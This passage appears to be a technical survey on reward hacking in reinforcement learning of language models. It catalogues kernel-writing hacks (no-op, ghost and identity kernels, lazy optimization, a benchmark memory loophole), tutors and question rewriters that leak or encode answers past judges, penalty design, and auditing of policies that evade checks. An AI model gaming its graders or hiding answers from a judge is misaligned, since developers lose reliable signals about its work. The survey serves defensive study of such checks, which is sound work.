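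For a larger model with 14 billion parameters, the share of hacked programs on fused tasks fell from about 20 percent at the start of training to about 3 percent. On single operations, the share ended at 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for AutoTriton. These figures leave out any hacks the check can't detect, because the same check determined which programs counted as hacks.

Liu and colleagues did not test TritonRL's judge and the execution check side by side, and the two enforce different rules. One program that Liu and colleagues present as a good solution uses Triton kernels for most of the computation but leaves a convolution to PyTorch, whose libraries already do it very efficiently. TritonRL's judge would reject that program because the judge's instructions forbid using PyTorch's convolution.

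AutoTriton's score depends heavily on the choice of rule. Liu and colleagues counted 30.6 percent of its programs for fused tasks as correct, free of hacks and at least as fast as the reference. Woo and colleagues didn't require speed, but counted only 1 percent of those tasks as solved in ten attempts. The two teams used different hardware and prompts, but their definitions of cheating probably explain much of the gap.

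Tests that run the code can also have loopholes. *Kevin* reports one in KernelBench, which ran the reference program just before the new one. The new program's output could be placed in memory that still held the reference's correct answer, so a new program that calculated only part of the result could pass. Its fix was to run the new program first.

### Six types of hack in the GPT-5 study

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 to write Triton kernels and identified six types of hack. They checked the program's structure, then used a judge.

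The first step, static reachability analysis, starts from the part of the program that the test runs. It lists every function and class named there, then every one named inside those, and so on until it finds nothing new. At least one kernel must be on the list, or the program earns 0. This check is stricter than searching for the marker because a kernel that no other code references doesn't count.

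The table lists the six hacks and compares this check with AutoTriton's marker and Liu and colleagues' record of kernels that run. The results follow from how each check works and assume the program contains no other kernel.

| Hack | What the program does | Marker | Reachable kernel | Kernel runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's operation and has no kernel of its own | Caught | Caught | Caught |
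| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Ghost optimization | Calls the kernel only under a condition that never holds | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Identity kernel | Has PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a kernel | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| No-op kernel | Uses kernels to add zero or multiply by one | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | Missed | Missed | Missed |

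Reachability analysis misses the ghost optimization because it follows names without testing whether a condition can ever be true. Running the program shows whether the condition is met. But in the last three rows the kernel does run, so catching those cases requires checking what the kernel contributes.

Tehrani and colleagues use a GPT-5 judge for these cases and run it only on programs that pass the first step. Its prompt describes the known types of hack and includes a category for unknown ones. GPT-5 is also the model they were training, so the judge might miss some of the tricks the policy finds.

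Training raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in one attempt from 43.7 to 77.0 percent. Tehrani and colleagues don't report how often each hack occurred or how many hacks the judge missed, so the results can't show which of the two steps mattered more.

### Kernels that run but do little

A policy can also comply with every rule against fake kernels and still do almost nothing useful. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization. In their example, a task involves several operations, but the model writes a real kernel only for a simple sum and leaves the rest to PyTorch. The kernel runs and the program uses its correct result, but it accounts for only 0.014 percent of GPU time. In the better solution with the PyTorch convolution, the model's kernels account for 86 percent.

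*Kevin* reports the same behaviour on fused tasks, where even its stronger model wrote kernels for easy steps and left the convolution unchanged. In response, it gives a score of 0 to any program that uses PyTorch's functional operations. This rule forces the policy to write a kernel for the convolution, even when PyTorch's version is faster than any the policy can write.

Lazy kernels are hard to notice if the target is only to match the reference's speed. During Liu and colleagues' training, the share of correct programs at least as fast as the reference rose steadily, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stopped improving after about 100 steps. AutoTriton had a similar gap. On fused tasks, 30.6 percent of its programs met the lower standard and 9.2 percent met the higher one.

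Liu and colleagues first suspected that unstable training was to blame. Correcting for it made the training smoother but hardly raised the share of programs that were 1.2 times as fast. They then changed the reward for a correct program to

1 + speedup + (time in the model's kernels / total time on the graphics processor)

Under this reward, a lazy program that runs at the reference's speed scores about 2.00, while an equally fast program whose kernels take 86 percent of the running time scores 2.86. A filter on the training data also discarded programs whose kernels took less than 30 percent of the time, kept those above 40 percent, and kept a larger fraction of those in between as the kernels' share rose.

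A policy might try to exploit the new term by making its kernels slower, since they would then take a larger share of the time. Let t be the reference's running time, k the time in the model's kernels and o the time for everything else. The last two terms of the reward add up to

t / (o + k) + k / (o + k) = (t + k) / (o + k)

Increasing k lowers this sum as long as o is smaller than t. With t = 10 and o = 5, for example, raising k from 5 to 10 lowers the sum from 1.5 to 1.33. Slowing the kernels therefore helps only if the rest of the program already takes longer than the whole reference, with one exception. Liu and colleagues cap the speedup at 3, so a program faster than that could slow its kernels slightly without reducing the speedup term, but they report that such speedups are uncommon.

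The two changes raised the share of programs that were at least 1.2 times as fast. For the final 8-billion-parameter model, this share was 20.0 percent on fused tasks, up from 5.6 percent before reinforcement learning.

Most of that advantage disappeared with a stronger baseline. When Liu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the reference compiled by PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically, only 0.8 percent of the model's programs for fused tasks were at least 1.2 times as fast. GPT-5's share fell from 28.6 to 3.6 percent. The kernels were real and performed a substantial part of the computation, but much of their measured speedup came from comparison with an unoptimized reference.

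## Tests of what a text gives away

A developer can measure what a passage of prose enables a reader to do, even though prose can't be run like a program. The reader can be a language model that assigns a probability to the answer, or a simulated student that attempts a problem after a lesson.

### Searching a hint for the answer

The weakest version of the test searches the text for the answer itself. Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, used this test to check hints for 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. A small model, Mistral-7B or Aya-8B, played the student. When its answer was wrong, a Llama model playing the tutor received the problem, the wrong answer and the correct one. The tutor then wrote a hint as a question, under instructions not to include the correct answer or any fragment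 of it.

The search matched the answer only as a stand-alone number, so an answer of 5 would match "5 apples" but not "15 apples". The table gives the range of leakage rates across both students and four ways of prompting for hints.

| Tutor | Seven languages with much training text | Four languages with little |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2–1.4% | 0.5–8.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1–0.8% | 1.3–2.2% |

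The highest rate, 8.3 percent, came from the smaller tutor when both its instructions and its hints were in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu or Thai.

These percentages understate how often a hint contained the answer, because Tonga and colleagues divided by all the problems, including those the student solved without a hint. In the first group of languages, Aya solved 70 to 74 percent of the problems on the first attempt, so the rate per hint would be three to four times as high. Dividing by all the problems also accounts for part of the gap between the groups. When the larger tutor gave Aya English hints, the reported rates were 0.5 and 1.8 percent, but the rates per hint would be about 1.8 and 2.1 percent.

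The researchers acknowledge that the search produces some false alarms, but they didn't measure how many. It also misses answers written in words or Bengali digits. Hints that led the student to the correct answer rarely contained it, which suggests that verbatim leaks explain little of the students' improvement. Paraphrased leaks could still explain some of it.

### The drop in perplexity after a rewrite

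A language model can detect some of these disguised leaks. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes ReQueR, which trains a 4-billion-parameter model, the refiner, to rewrite questions. A second model, the solver, answers the rewritten question, and the refiner earns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct. The researchers want clearer questions, but the refiner could also earn the reward by working out the answer and writing it into the question.

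Their penalty uses perplexity, or how improbable a model finds a text. For an answer a of L tokens and a question q,

PPL(a | q) = exp( −(1/L) · log p(a | q) )

For an answer of a single token, this is 1 divided by the answer's probability. A separate judge model computes the perplexity of the correct answer after the original question x and after the rewritten question x′. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

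R = (1 if the solver is correct, otherwise 0) − λ · (1 if PPL(a | x) / PPL(a | x′) > τ, otherwise 0)

Zhou and colleagues set λ to 1 and the threshold τ to 5. Here is an example with invented numbers for a one-token answer, 42:

| Question | Probability of "42" | Perplexity | Ratio to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 50 | – |
| Rewritten more clearly | 5% | 20 | 2.5 |
| Rewritten with "the total is six times seven" | 80% | 1.25 | 40 |

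Only the last version loses a point, although a search for "42" would find nothing in it.

The researchers tried the test on a problem about the number of real roots of an equation, where the answer is 7. The hint "The answer equals 2³ − 1" lowered the perplexity from 35.8 to 2.05, a ratio of 17.5. Spelling the answer as "seven" gave a ratio of 32.6.

They also inserted leaks into rewritten mathematics questions and measured how well different thresholds separated the leaking rewrites from honest ones. A threshold of 1.5 gave 83 percent precision and 96 percent recall. A threshold of 4 gave 97 percent precision and 87 percent recall, while a threshold of 10 raised precision only to 98 percent and cut recall to 50 percent. This was a static test, with no policy training against it.

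The best evidence from training comes from a run without the penalty, in which accuracy on validation problems rose faster at first and then declined, which the researchers attribute to leaking. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of three solvers got right.

| Solver and test | Original question | Refiner trained without the penalty | Refiner trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 49.1 | 53.8 | 54.4 |
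| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM-Plus | 45.3 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 46.1 | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Plus | 67.2 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH-500 | 76.7 | 81.2 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, GSM-Plus | 81.8 | 83.8 | 85.4 |

The penalty helped in every case, but by only 0.6 to 2.2 points. Zhou and colleagues warn that a refiner that leaks answers fails catastrophically with new solvers, yet the refiner trained without the penalty still improved all three. They report accuracy but not the number of leaks, so the comparison doesn't show how much leaking the penalty prevented.

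### Coded answers and helpful explanations

Perplexity can't fall below 1, so an answer that starts with a perplexity under 5 can never trigger the penalty. Zhou and colleagues see this as an advantage because the test doesn't penalize harmless rewrites of easy questions. For example, rewriting "What is 1+1?" as a request for the sum of 1 and 1 lowers the perplexity only from 1.26 to 1.08. But the refiner could also add "the answer is 2" without a penalty. It could likewise give away the answer to a question with four options if the judge model assigns the options equal probability, since the perplexity is then 4. The refiner's training problems came from mathematics collections, where few answers are this easy to guess.

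A leak raises the ratio less when the answer is long, because perplexity averages over tokens. The ratio is the factor by which the answer's probability increases, raised to the power 1/L, where L is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose an answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 10 percent, and the rewrite gives away the first two. The whole answer becomes 100 times as likely, but the ratio is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2, which is below the threshold.

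A refiner might also encode the answer in a form that the solver can decode but the judge model can't, because the solver writes out its reasoning first and the judge model scores the answer immediately. The phrase "the result equals 17 × 23 − 384" gives a solver the answer 7 after a short calculation, but it may barely raise the probability that the judge model assigns to 7. Letting the judge model reason first would expose such codes, but it would also raise the answer's probability after any clarification that helps the solver, and the refiner is supposed to write such clarifications.

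Even without that change, the test can penalize a good explanation. The refiner rewrote "the sum of all of the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200" as a series that starts at 102, ends at 198 and rises in steps of 3. In another rewrite, it added a reminder that the powers of the imaginary unit i repeat every four exponents. Zhou and colleagues present both as useful strategies, though they arguably do part of the solver's work. If a rewrite like these raised the answer's probability from 2 to 11 percent, the ratio would be 5.5 and the refiner would lose the whole reward for a correct answer.

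### Explanations that leak labels

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) faced this problem earlier, in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, when they measured whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. An explanation that merely restates the answer would get a perfect score, so they had a second model, the simulator, predict the answer from the question alone, the explanation alone, and both together. They counted an explanation as leaking if the simulator could predict the answer from it alone.

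For each explanation, the gain is 1 if the simulator needed it to get the answer right, −1 if it misled the simulator, and 0 if it made no difference. The final score gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight:

LAS = ½ · (average gain on leaking explanations + average gain on the others)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, with an average gain of 0.40, and the other 20 have an average gain of 0.05. The plain average gain is 0.33, mostly because of the leaking explanations, while LAS is 0.225.

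Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in itself. By the simulator's measure, about 85 percent of human explanations for a set of common-sense questions leaked the answer, as did about 97 percent of those for a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A filter that rejected every leak would have rejected most of the human explanations.

The result also depends on the reader. When three of the researchers took the simulator's place for 600 cases, they found 428 leaks, 87 of which (about 20 percent) the simulator had missed. The simulator was T5-Base, a small model by current standards, but a stronger model would still miss leaks that only a more capable reader could decode.

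They then used the idea in training. The objective rewarded explanations that made the answer predictable when combined with the question and penalized those that made it predictable on their own. In principle, this doesn't penalize a clarification that is useless without the question. ReQueR can't make this distinction because its rewritten text contains the question. The effect was modest. In one setting leakage fell from 85.6 to 75.2 percent, and only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

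### A tutor tested on the same problem

With a tutor, a developer can measure the effect on a student directly. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* does this with a method that later work calls TutorRL. A 7-billion-parameter tutor discusses a problem with a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, for up to 16 turns. The student then attempts the same problem eight times with the conversation still in view. The main part of the reward is

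R = s − λ · (1 if any judge verdict is a rejection, otherwise 0)

where s is the share of correct attempts. A language-model judge reads the conversation twice for leakage and twice for tone and length, and all four verdicts must be favourable to avoid the deduction.

The student can copy an answer from the conversation, so revealing the answer raises s, and the penalty has to outweigh that gain. The table shows results on 500 new problems, with a different model judging leakage. The middle column gives the increase in the student's success rate after the lesson, in percentage points.

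| Tutor | Increase in success rate | Conversations with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Gate, with a reward of −1 after a rejection | 12.6 | 5.3% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the leakage rate. Larger penalties mostly reduced it, but the tutor with λ = 0.75 leaked less than those with λ = 1 and 1.25, possibly because of chance differences between runs.

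The right penalty weight λ depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose the student always succeeds after hearing the answer and succeeds with probability s after honest teaching. If the judge rejects a fraction q of the conversations that give the answer away, telling earns an average reward of 1 − qλ and teaching earns s. Telling therefore earns more when qλ is less than 1 − s. With q at 0.8 and s at 0.6, any λ above 0.5 makes teaching the better choice. On a hard problem with s at 0.1, λ has to exceed 1.125. A weight large enough for hard problems also imposes a large penalty each time the judge wrongly rejects honest teaching on an easy one.

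With a gate, a conversation in which the judge catches a leak gets the same negative reward however well the student does, so the two terms don't need to be balanced in that case. But the gated tutor leaked about as much as the one with λ = 1.5 and helped the student less. Adding private planning before each of the tutor's turns raised the gated version's gain to 20.5 points, with leakage at 6.9 percent. These differences are too irregular to favour either form of penalty.

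### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

*The Assistance Dilemma* changes the student's test so that telling no longer pays. Its method, EDUARDO, works as follows:

1. A language model writes a variant of each problem with new numbers or a new story but the same solution method. For example, a question about the prime factors of 85,085 becomes one about 34,034.
2. The simulated student attempts the variant 16 times without a lesson. The share of correct attempts is p₀.
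3. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem.
4. A program replaces everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)".
5. The student attempts the variant 16 times with only its own side of the conversation in view. The share of correct attempts is p₁.
6. A judge decides whether everything the tutor stated was correct and whether the tutor handed over the solution.

If the student improved, the learning gain is

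g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Otherwise, the gain g is p₁ − p₀. A student who goes from 25 to 55 percent has a gain of 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. The tutor receives g if the conversation passes both gates and −0.2 if it fails either. Another rule reduces positive gains when the tutor's messages or private reasoning are too long.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor with the full method, then removed one part at a time and tested each version on 494 new problems. The last column comes from a separate benchmark, in which a reward model compared the tutor's replies with those of human teachers.

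| Version | Learning gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| With the tutor's words visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution in 61 percent of conversations, with almost the same learning gain. The 95 percent confidence intervals for handover are far apart, at 27 to 35 percent with the gates and 57 to 65 percent without, while those for the gain overlap almost completely. The 13 percent in the last row is unreliable because 27 percent of the tutor's turns in that version reached the student empty, and an empty turn can't hand over the solution. These turns were empty because the tutor's private reasoning had used up the space.

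The researchers conclude that the simulated student gains about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it, so handing over the solution doesn't change the reward unless a gate lowers it. The similar gains across versions are consistent with this, but comparing the same tutor's conversations with and without a handover would test it more directly. It is also unclear whether training without the gates raised or lowered the handover rate. The untrained tutor's rate was 17 percent, but 70 percent of its turns were empty. The researchers trained each version only once, at one size.

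### Removing the profit and adding a cost

The new test removes the advantage of telling over teaching, and the gates add a penalty. A designer may need both, as the following example shows. Suppose telling earns a reward of 1 and teaching earns 0.5 on the original problem with the conversation visible. On a new problem with the tutor's words hidden, each earns 0.25. The gate gives a reward of −0.2 after a rejection, and the judge catches a random 30 percent of handovers.

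| Student's test | Gate | Average reward for telling | Average reward for teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, conversation in view | No | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Same problem, conversation in view | Yes | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| New problem, tutor's words hidden | No | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| New problem, tutor's words hidden | Yes | 0.12 | 0.25 |

As long as telling earns more reward than teaching, a judge this weak can't stop it. Once that advantage is gone, the same judge makes teaching the better choice, provided it rejects honest teaching less often than it catches handovers. This explains how one setting of the gates could work for tutors from 4 to 27 billion parameters, whereas TutorRL's results depended on λ.

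The third row creates no pressure on the policy to change, so a tutor that starts out giving away solutions can keep doing so. The untrained Qwen3-14B, for example, gave away the solution in 98 percent of conversations. ReQueR's penalty can have a similar effect. With λ = 1, a rewrite that leaks the correct answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as an honest rewrite that the solver gets wrong. On a problem where every honest rewrite fails, leaking neither raises nor lowers the reward.

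Removing the extra reward for telling also limits the damage from predictable misses. Suppose the judge always misses a handover phrased as a leading question. If telling earns more reward than teaching, training pushes the policy toward leading questions. If both earn the same, the gate reduces the handovers that the judge detects, and the reward does not favour leading questions over honest teaching.

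Hiding the tutor's words may not remove all the benefit, because the student's words stay visible. During development, the researchers saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which they call "answer-echo laundering". Having the student repeat the old problem's answer is little help on the new problem, but having them repeat a method could help. The researchers' factual-correctness judge therefore also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates words for the student to repeat.

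The new test can also remove the reward for good teaching. In a separate set of tutoring scenarios after training, the 27-billion-parameter tutor never asked students to work independently. The researchers explain that the benefits of independent work appear over several problems, while each training conversation covers only one.

### What the judge counts as telling

A gate penalizes only what its judge recognizes as a handover. TutorRL's judge mainly rejects tutors that give the full answer at the start or reveal the key steps without involving the student. EDUARDO's judge also rejects a tutor that names the method before the student has tried anything, and it counts a question that contains the key step as telling. It must quote the tutor's words as evidence to reject a conversation for a handover.

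The two definitions give very different results for the same model. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked in 29 percent of conversations in TutorRL's evaluation and 93 percent in EDUARDO's. TutorRL training with a penalty lowered the rate to between 5 and 25 percent by TutorRL's standard, but by EDUARDO's, a TutorRL tutor still revealed the solution in 83 percent of conversations. The tutor may have learned to give help in forms that the first judge accepted, but the comparison can't establish this because the evaluations also used different judge models and different instructions for the tutor.

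One conversation in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* shows how hard it is to separate guiding a student from giving away the answer. In the math problem, a student meant to square a number but pressed the square-root key and got 9. The tutor, trained with λ = 0.75, wrote that the correct answer would have been 81 and added "we're not giving the answer away". The simulated student repeated 81, and the tutor congratulated it. The paper presents this as an example of good guidance. The answer is also wrong, because the original number was 81 and its square is 6,561. TutorRL's judge had no instruction to check the tutor's mathematics, but EDUARDO's factual-correctness gate covers such errors.

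EDUARDO's smallest tutor handed over the solution in 31 percent of conversations despite the gates. Qwen3.6-27B judged the conversations during training, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them afterwards. The training judge may fail to detect the remaining handovers, or it may detect them but the tutor hadn't yet learned to avoid them. Running the training judge on the same 494 conversations would help separate these explanations.

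## Setting a penalty and auditing it during training

After choosing a check, a developer has to decide how a flag changes the reward. Once training starts, the developer also has to find out whether the policy is following the rule or evading the check.

### Subtracting, multiplying and gating

Besides subtracting a penalty or using a gate, a developer can multiply the task reward by a validity score, which is 1 for an output with no violation and 0 for an output that violates the constraint completely. The table compares the three forms on invented outputs from a summarizer. C is the share of the output that the check flags as copied. Subtraction deducts 0.5 × C, multiplication uses 1 − C as the validity score, and the gate sets the reward to zero when C is above 0.5.

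| Output | Task reward | C | Subtraction | Multiplication | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest summary | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Partly copied summary | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Verbatim copy of the key passage | 1.0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant original text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant copied text | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Disguised copy that the check misses | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

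Under subtraction, the verbatim copy still gets a higher reward than the honest summary because its high task reward outweighs the penalty. A deduction above 0.6 would reverse that order. Multiplication and the gate reduce the verbatim copy's reward to zero, however well it does the task. The partly copied summary beats the honest one under all three forms, and its reward is highest under the gate, which gives the full task reward below its threshold. The disguised copy always gets the highest reward because the check doesn't detect it.

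The two irrelevant texts also show that when the penalty is subtracted, a policy that can't do the task can still raise its reward by avoiding the penalty. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) observed this with length penalties in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. Subtraction quickly shortened the answers and lowered the task reward at every penalty weight they tried. They instead multiplied the reward by 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group), so a wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is. On a set of competition problems, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1 percent with an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1 percent and 11,079 tokens without length control.

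Some earlier methods penalized length only when the answer was correct. Li and colleagues report that this rule fails when the reward is a continuous score, since no particular score marks an answer as correct. Their results may not fully apply to copying, because a program can measure length exactly but can't measure copying as precisely.

Multiplication also requires the task reward to be non-negative. If an output has a reward of −2 and a validity score of 0.5, the product is −1, so the violation raises the reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes this problem in robotics, where a factor meant to punish violations also shrank the other penalties. It recommends keeping every reward term non-negative. Many reward models give negative scores, so a developer would have to rescale them before multiplying.

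Like a ban on exact strings, a subtracted penalty can work well when breaking the rule doesn't help with the task. *RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for its final result and separately penalizes rule violations during the task. Agents trained only on results broke the rules in nearly every episode, while agents trained with the penalty almost never did and still usually succeeded. A program could also check these rules, so this is an easier case for a penalty than most copying.

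### How large a penalty should be

*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) tested several penalty sizes on an assistant for financial advisers. The assistant could earn up to 3 points for format, correctness and efficiency, and lost a fixed amount if a check found a banned statement, such as a promise of guaranteed returns. A penalty of 5 was too small, 10 was enough, and 20 brought no further improvement.

A penalty of 5 already puts every flagged answer below every unflagged one, so it may have been too small because the check missed violations. If the check catches a random 15 percent of violations, a violating answer that would otherwise score 3 averages 2.25 with a penalty of 5 and 1.5 with a penalty of 10. Only the larger penalty puts it below a clean answer that scores 2. Liu doesn't report the check's recall, and the evidence comes from one author's account of one system.

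GRPO also changes a penalty's effect because it divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose four of eight answers earn 3 points, three weaker ones earn 1, and the last would earn 3 but breaks the rule. The advantages are:

| Penalty | Good answers | Weak answers | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.83 | −0.38 | −2.19 |
| 10 | +0.63 | 0 | −2.53 |
| 20 | +0.51 | +0.20 | −2.62 |

Quadrupling the penalty barely changes how strongly training discourages the violation, but it turns the weak answers' advantage from negative to positive. A very large penalty can therefore reinforce weak answers just because they break no rule.

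*GDPO* (2026) avoids part of this problem by normalizing each reward term within the group before summing the terms. Doubling a penalty then has no effect, so the developer has to set the penalty's influence with a weight applied after normalization.

Li and colleagues choose the penalty's strength, α, by testing several values early in training and keeping the largest one that almost never gives a negative advantage to a top-scoring answer of average length. At their chosen value of 0.33, the model gave much shorter answers and kept most of its performance gains. At 1.0, its answers were shorter still, but it performed little better than the starting model. A developer could apply the same test to a copy penalty by checking that typical honest outputs with high task rewards keep a positive advantage.

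### When penalties add up

Several moderate penalties can add up to a very large one. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. The reward was highest for posts whose meaning resembled that of successful past posts, and typically ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. The developers then added penalties for several faults:

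- 0.2 to 0.3 for echoing the prompt
- 0.1 for posts too similar to others in the group
- 0.15 to 0.2 for repetition within a post
- 0.2 for suspicious patterns
- 0.2 for an empty response

The model began echoing its prompt, then the system prompt (the standing instructions it received with every task), and then other familiar text. Krishnan and Evans conclude that it had learned to avoid penalties instead of writing better posts. They cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent, which lowered the maximum total penalty from 2.8 to 0.85.

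The published amounts are inconsistent, because the paper also gives 0.85 as the total that caused the trouble. The lower ends of the listed ranges add up to 0.85, so the list may show the amounts after the repair. The paper recommends keeping the maximum total below half of a typical positive reward, but 0.85 is more than the highest typical reward.

The reported cut in the total penalty, from 2.8 to 0.85, could help by making echoing less attractive relative to writing original posts. Suppose an original post earns 0.6 before penalties and an echo that escapes the penalties earns 0.2. With a total penalty of 2.8, echoing earns more on average if more than 14 percent of original posts receive the full penalty. With a total penalty of 0.85, that threshold rises to 47 percent.

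Krishnan and Evans also made other changes, including rewording the system prompt, and they don't report a controlled comparison. Their account illustrates how stacked penalties might make a small model overcautious, but it can't establish a safe total penalty or show that cutting the penalties stopped the echoing.

### Text that the reward doesn't cover

A penalty can also fail because the reward depends on only part of the output. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries on a short-video platform, using the last video the user watched as context. The search system accepts at most 30 tokens, so each rewrite was cut to that length before it was scored.

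During a pilot, rewrites grew longer and more of them hit the length limit, while the reward kept improving. Wen and colleagues found two causes. The policy had learned to add phrases covering several possible intentions, which raised the relevance score for videos that users had clicked. The reward also did not account for truncation, so a rewrite cut off at the limit could score as well as one that ended properly.

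They multiplied the reward by two new terms. For a rewrite of L tokens, the first is

min(25 / L, 1)^0.05

which lowers the reward slightly above 25 tokens. The second is 0.98 if the rewrite was cut off and 1 otherwise. Together they take only about 3 percent from a rewrite that hits the limit. Such a small reduction can still matter, because the training method generates 30 rewrites per query and teaches the policy to prefer the two best to the two worst.

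The team trained two models on the same week of data, one with the new terms and one without. The terms lowered the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82 to 38 percent. The relevance score for clicked videos rose from 0.374 to 0.394, so the shorter rewrites were no worse by that measure. The comparison used a single pair of runs and doesn't separate the effects of the two terms.

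A copy check that reads only the first 500 words of a report has a similar gap, because the policy can copy after that point without penalty. Running the check on the whole report is a better remedy than a length penalty, which would also discourage long reports that contain no copied text.

### Keeping a second check out of the reward

The *CoRe* team noticed the problem because it tracked length and cutoffs, which were not yet part of the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a training record can't be relied on to reveal such problems without outside information. If a check accepts the same outputs in two situations, the rewards, updates and resulting policies are the same in both, even if all the accepted outputs are correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Nothing computed from the rewards, updates or policies can therefore tell the two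 situations apart. More logging helps only if it adds information about which outputs are correct.

A developer can get that information from a second check of a different kind. If the reward uses shared word sequences, for example, a language-model judge can compare the ideas in the output and the source. The two checks will disagree somewhat from the start, so the warning sign is disagreement that grows during training.

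*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used this method with mathematics problems. A small trained model supplied the reward, and GPT-4o scored each saved version of the policy on its answers to 1,000 training questions. The two scores diverged after about 450 iterations, and GPT-4o's score later fell steeply. Static tests had not revealed the problem, since the small model did well on them.

In the medical runs described earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training judge with three stronger models on 300 prompts every 25 iterations. With the weaker training judge, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. The training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show this decline.

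Calling three strong models this often is expensive, so the team also tested a cheaper signal. They had the policy write answers with the grading criteria in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers with the criteria removed. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' score. However, each of the four setups had only one training run, and the proof by Moya and colleagues means such a signal can't be guaranteed to always work. The signal is more useful for deciding when to call the stronger models than for replacing them.

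### Reading samples

A developer should also read outputs, comparing them with the source text when the rule concerns copying. High-reward outputs are a good place to start because training reinforces them. Suppose 2 percent of outputs are evasions and all of them are in the top tenth by reward. One in five outputs in that tenth is then an evasion, so reading 30 of them will almost certainly reveal at least one. Reading 30 outputs chosen at random would reveal at least one only 45 percent of the time.

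Only a random sample can put a limit on the overall rate. If a fraction p of outputs are evasions, the chance of finding none in n random outputs is

(1 − p)^n

With p = 1 percent and n = 300, this is about 5 percent. Finding no evasions in 300 random outputs therefore puts the rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 outputs with no evasions. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognizes every evasion. A reader who recognizes 80 percent of them can rule out only rates above about 1.25 percent with 300 outputs.

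An audit's result applies only to the version of the policy that produced the sample and to prompts like those in it. An evasion that occurs in 0.5 percent of outputs has a 22 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 300. If its odds then double every ten steps, it will occur in 84 percent of outputs 100 steps later. Developers therefore need to take new samples throughout training.

Comparing a model's responses to the same prompts before and after training shows whether a habit is new. The reader should not know which model wrote which output and, for a text penalty, should count disguised copies in both sets. The comparison matters because studies disagree about where exploits come from. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a comparison of weak and strengthened test suites suggesting that the starting model already wrote the wrong programs that appeared after training, but it also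 cites studies in which reinforcement learning amplified hacking.

### Choosing among runs with the held-out check

A held-out check stops being independent once a developer uses it to choose which run to keep. Part of the problem is chance. Suppose 20 runs all have a true evasion rate of 10 percent and the developer checks 100 outputs from each. The run with the lowest measured rate will typically show only 4 or 5 percent. Checking new outputs from that run would correct the estimate.

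Testing on new outputs doesn't help if the check predictably misses some kinds of copying. Suppose a held-out check catches paraphrases but misses translations. In one run, 10 percent of outputs are paraphrased copies, and in another, 30 percent are translated copies. The developer would choose the second run because the check finds no copies in it, and new samples would give the same result. Choosing among 20 runs puts much less pressure on a check than thousands of training updates, but it still favours the kinds of copying the check misses. The final evaluation therefore needs another check that wasn't used in training or selection.

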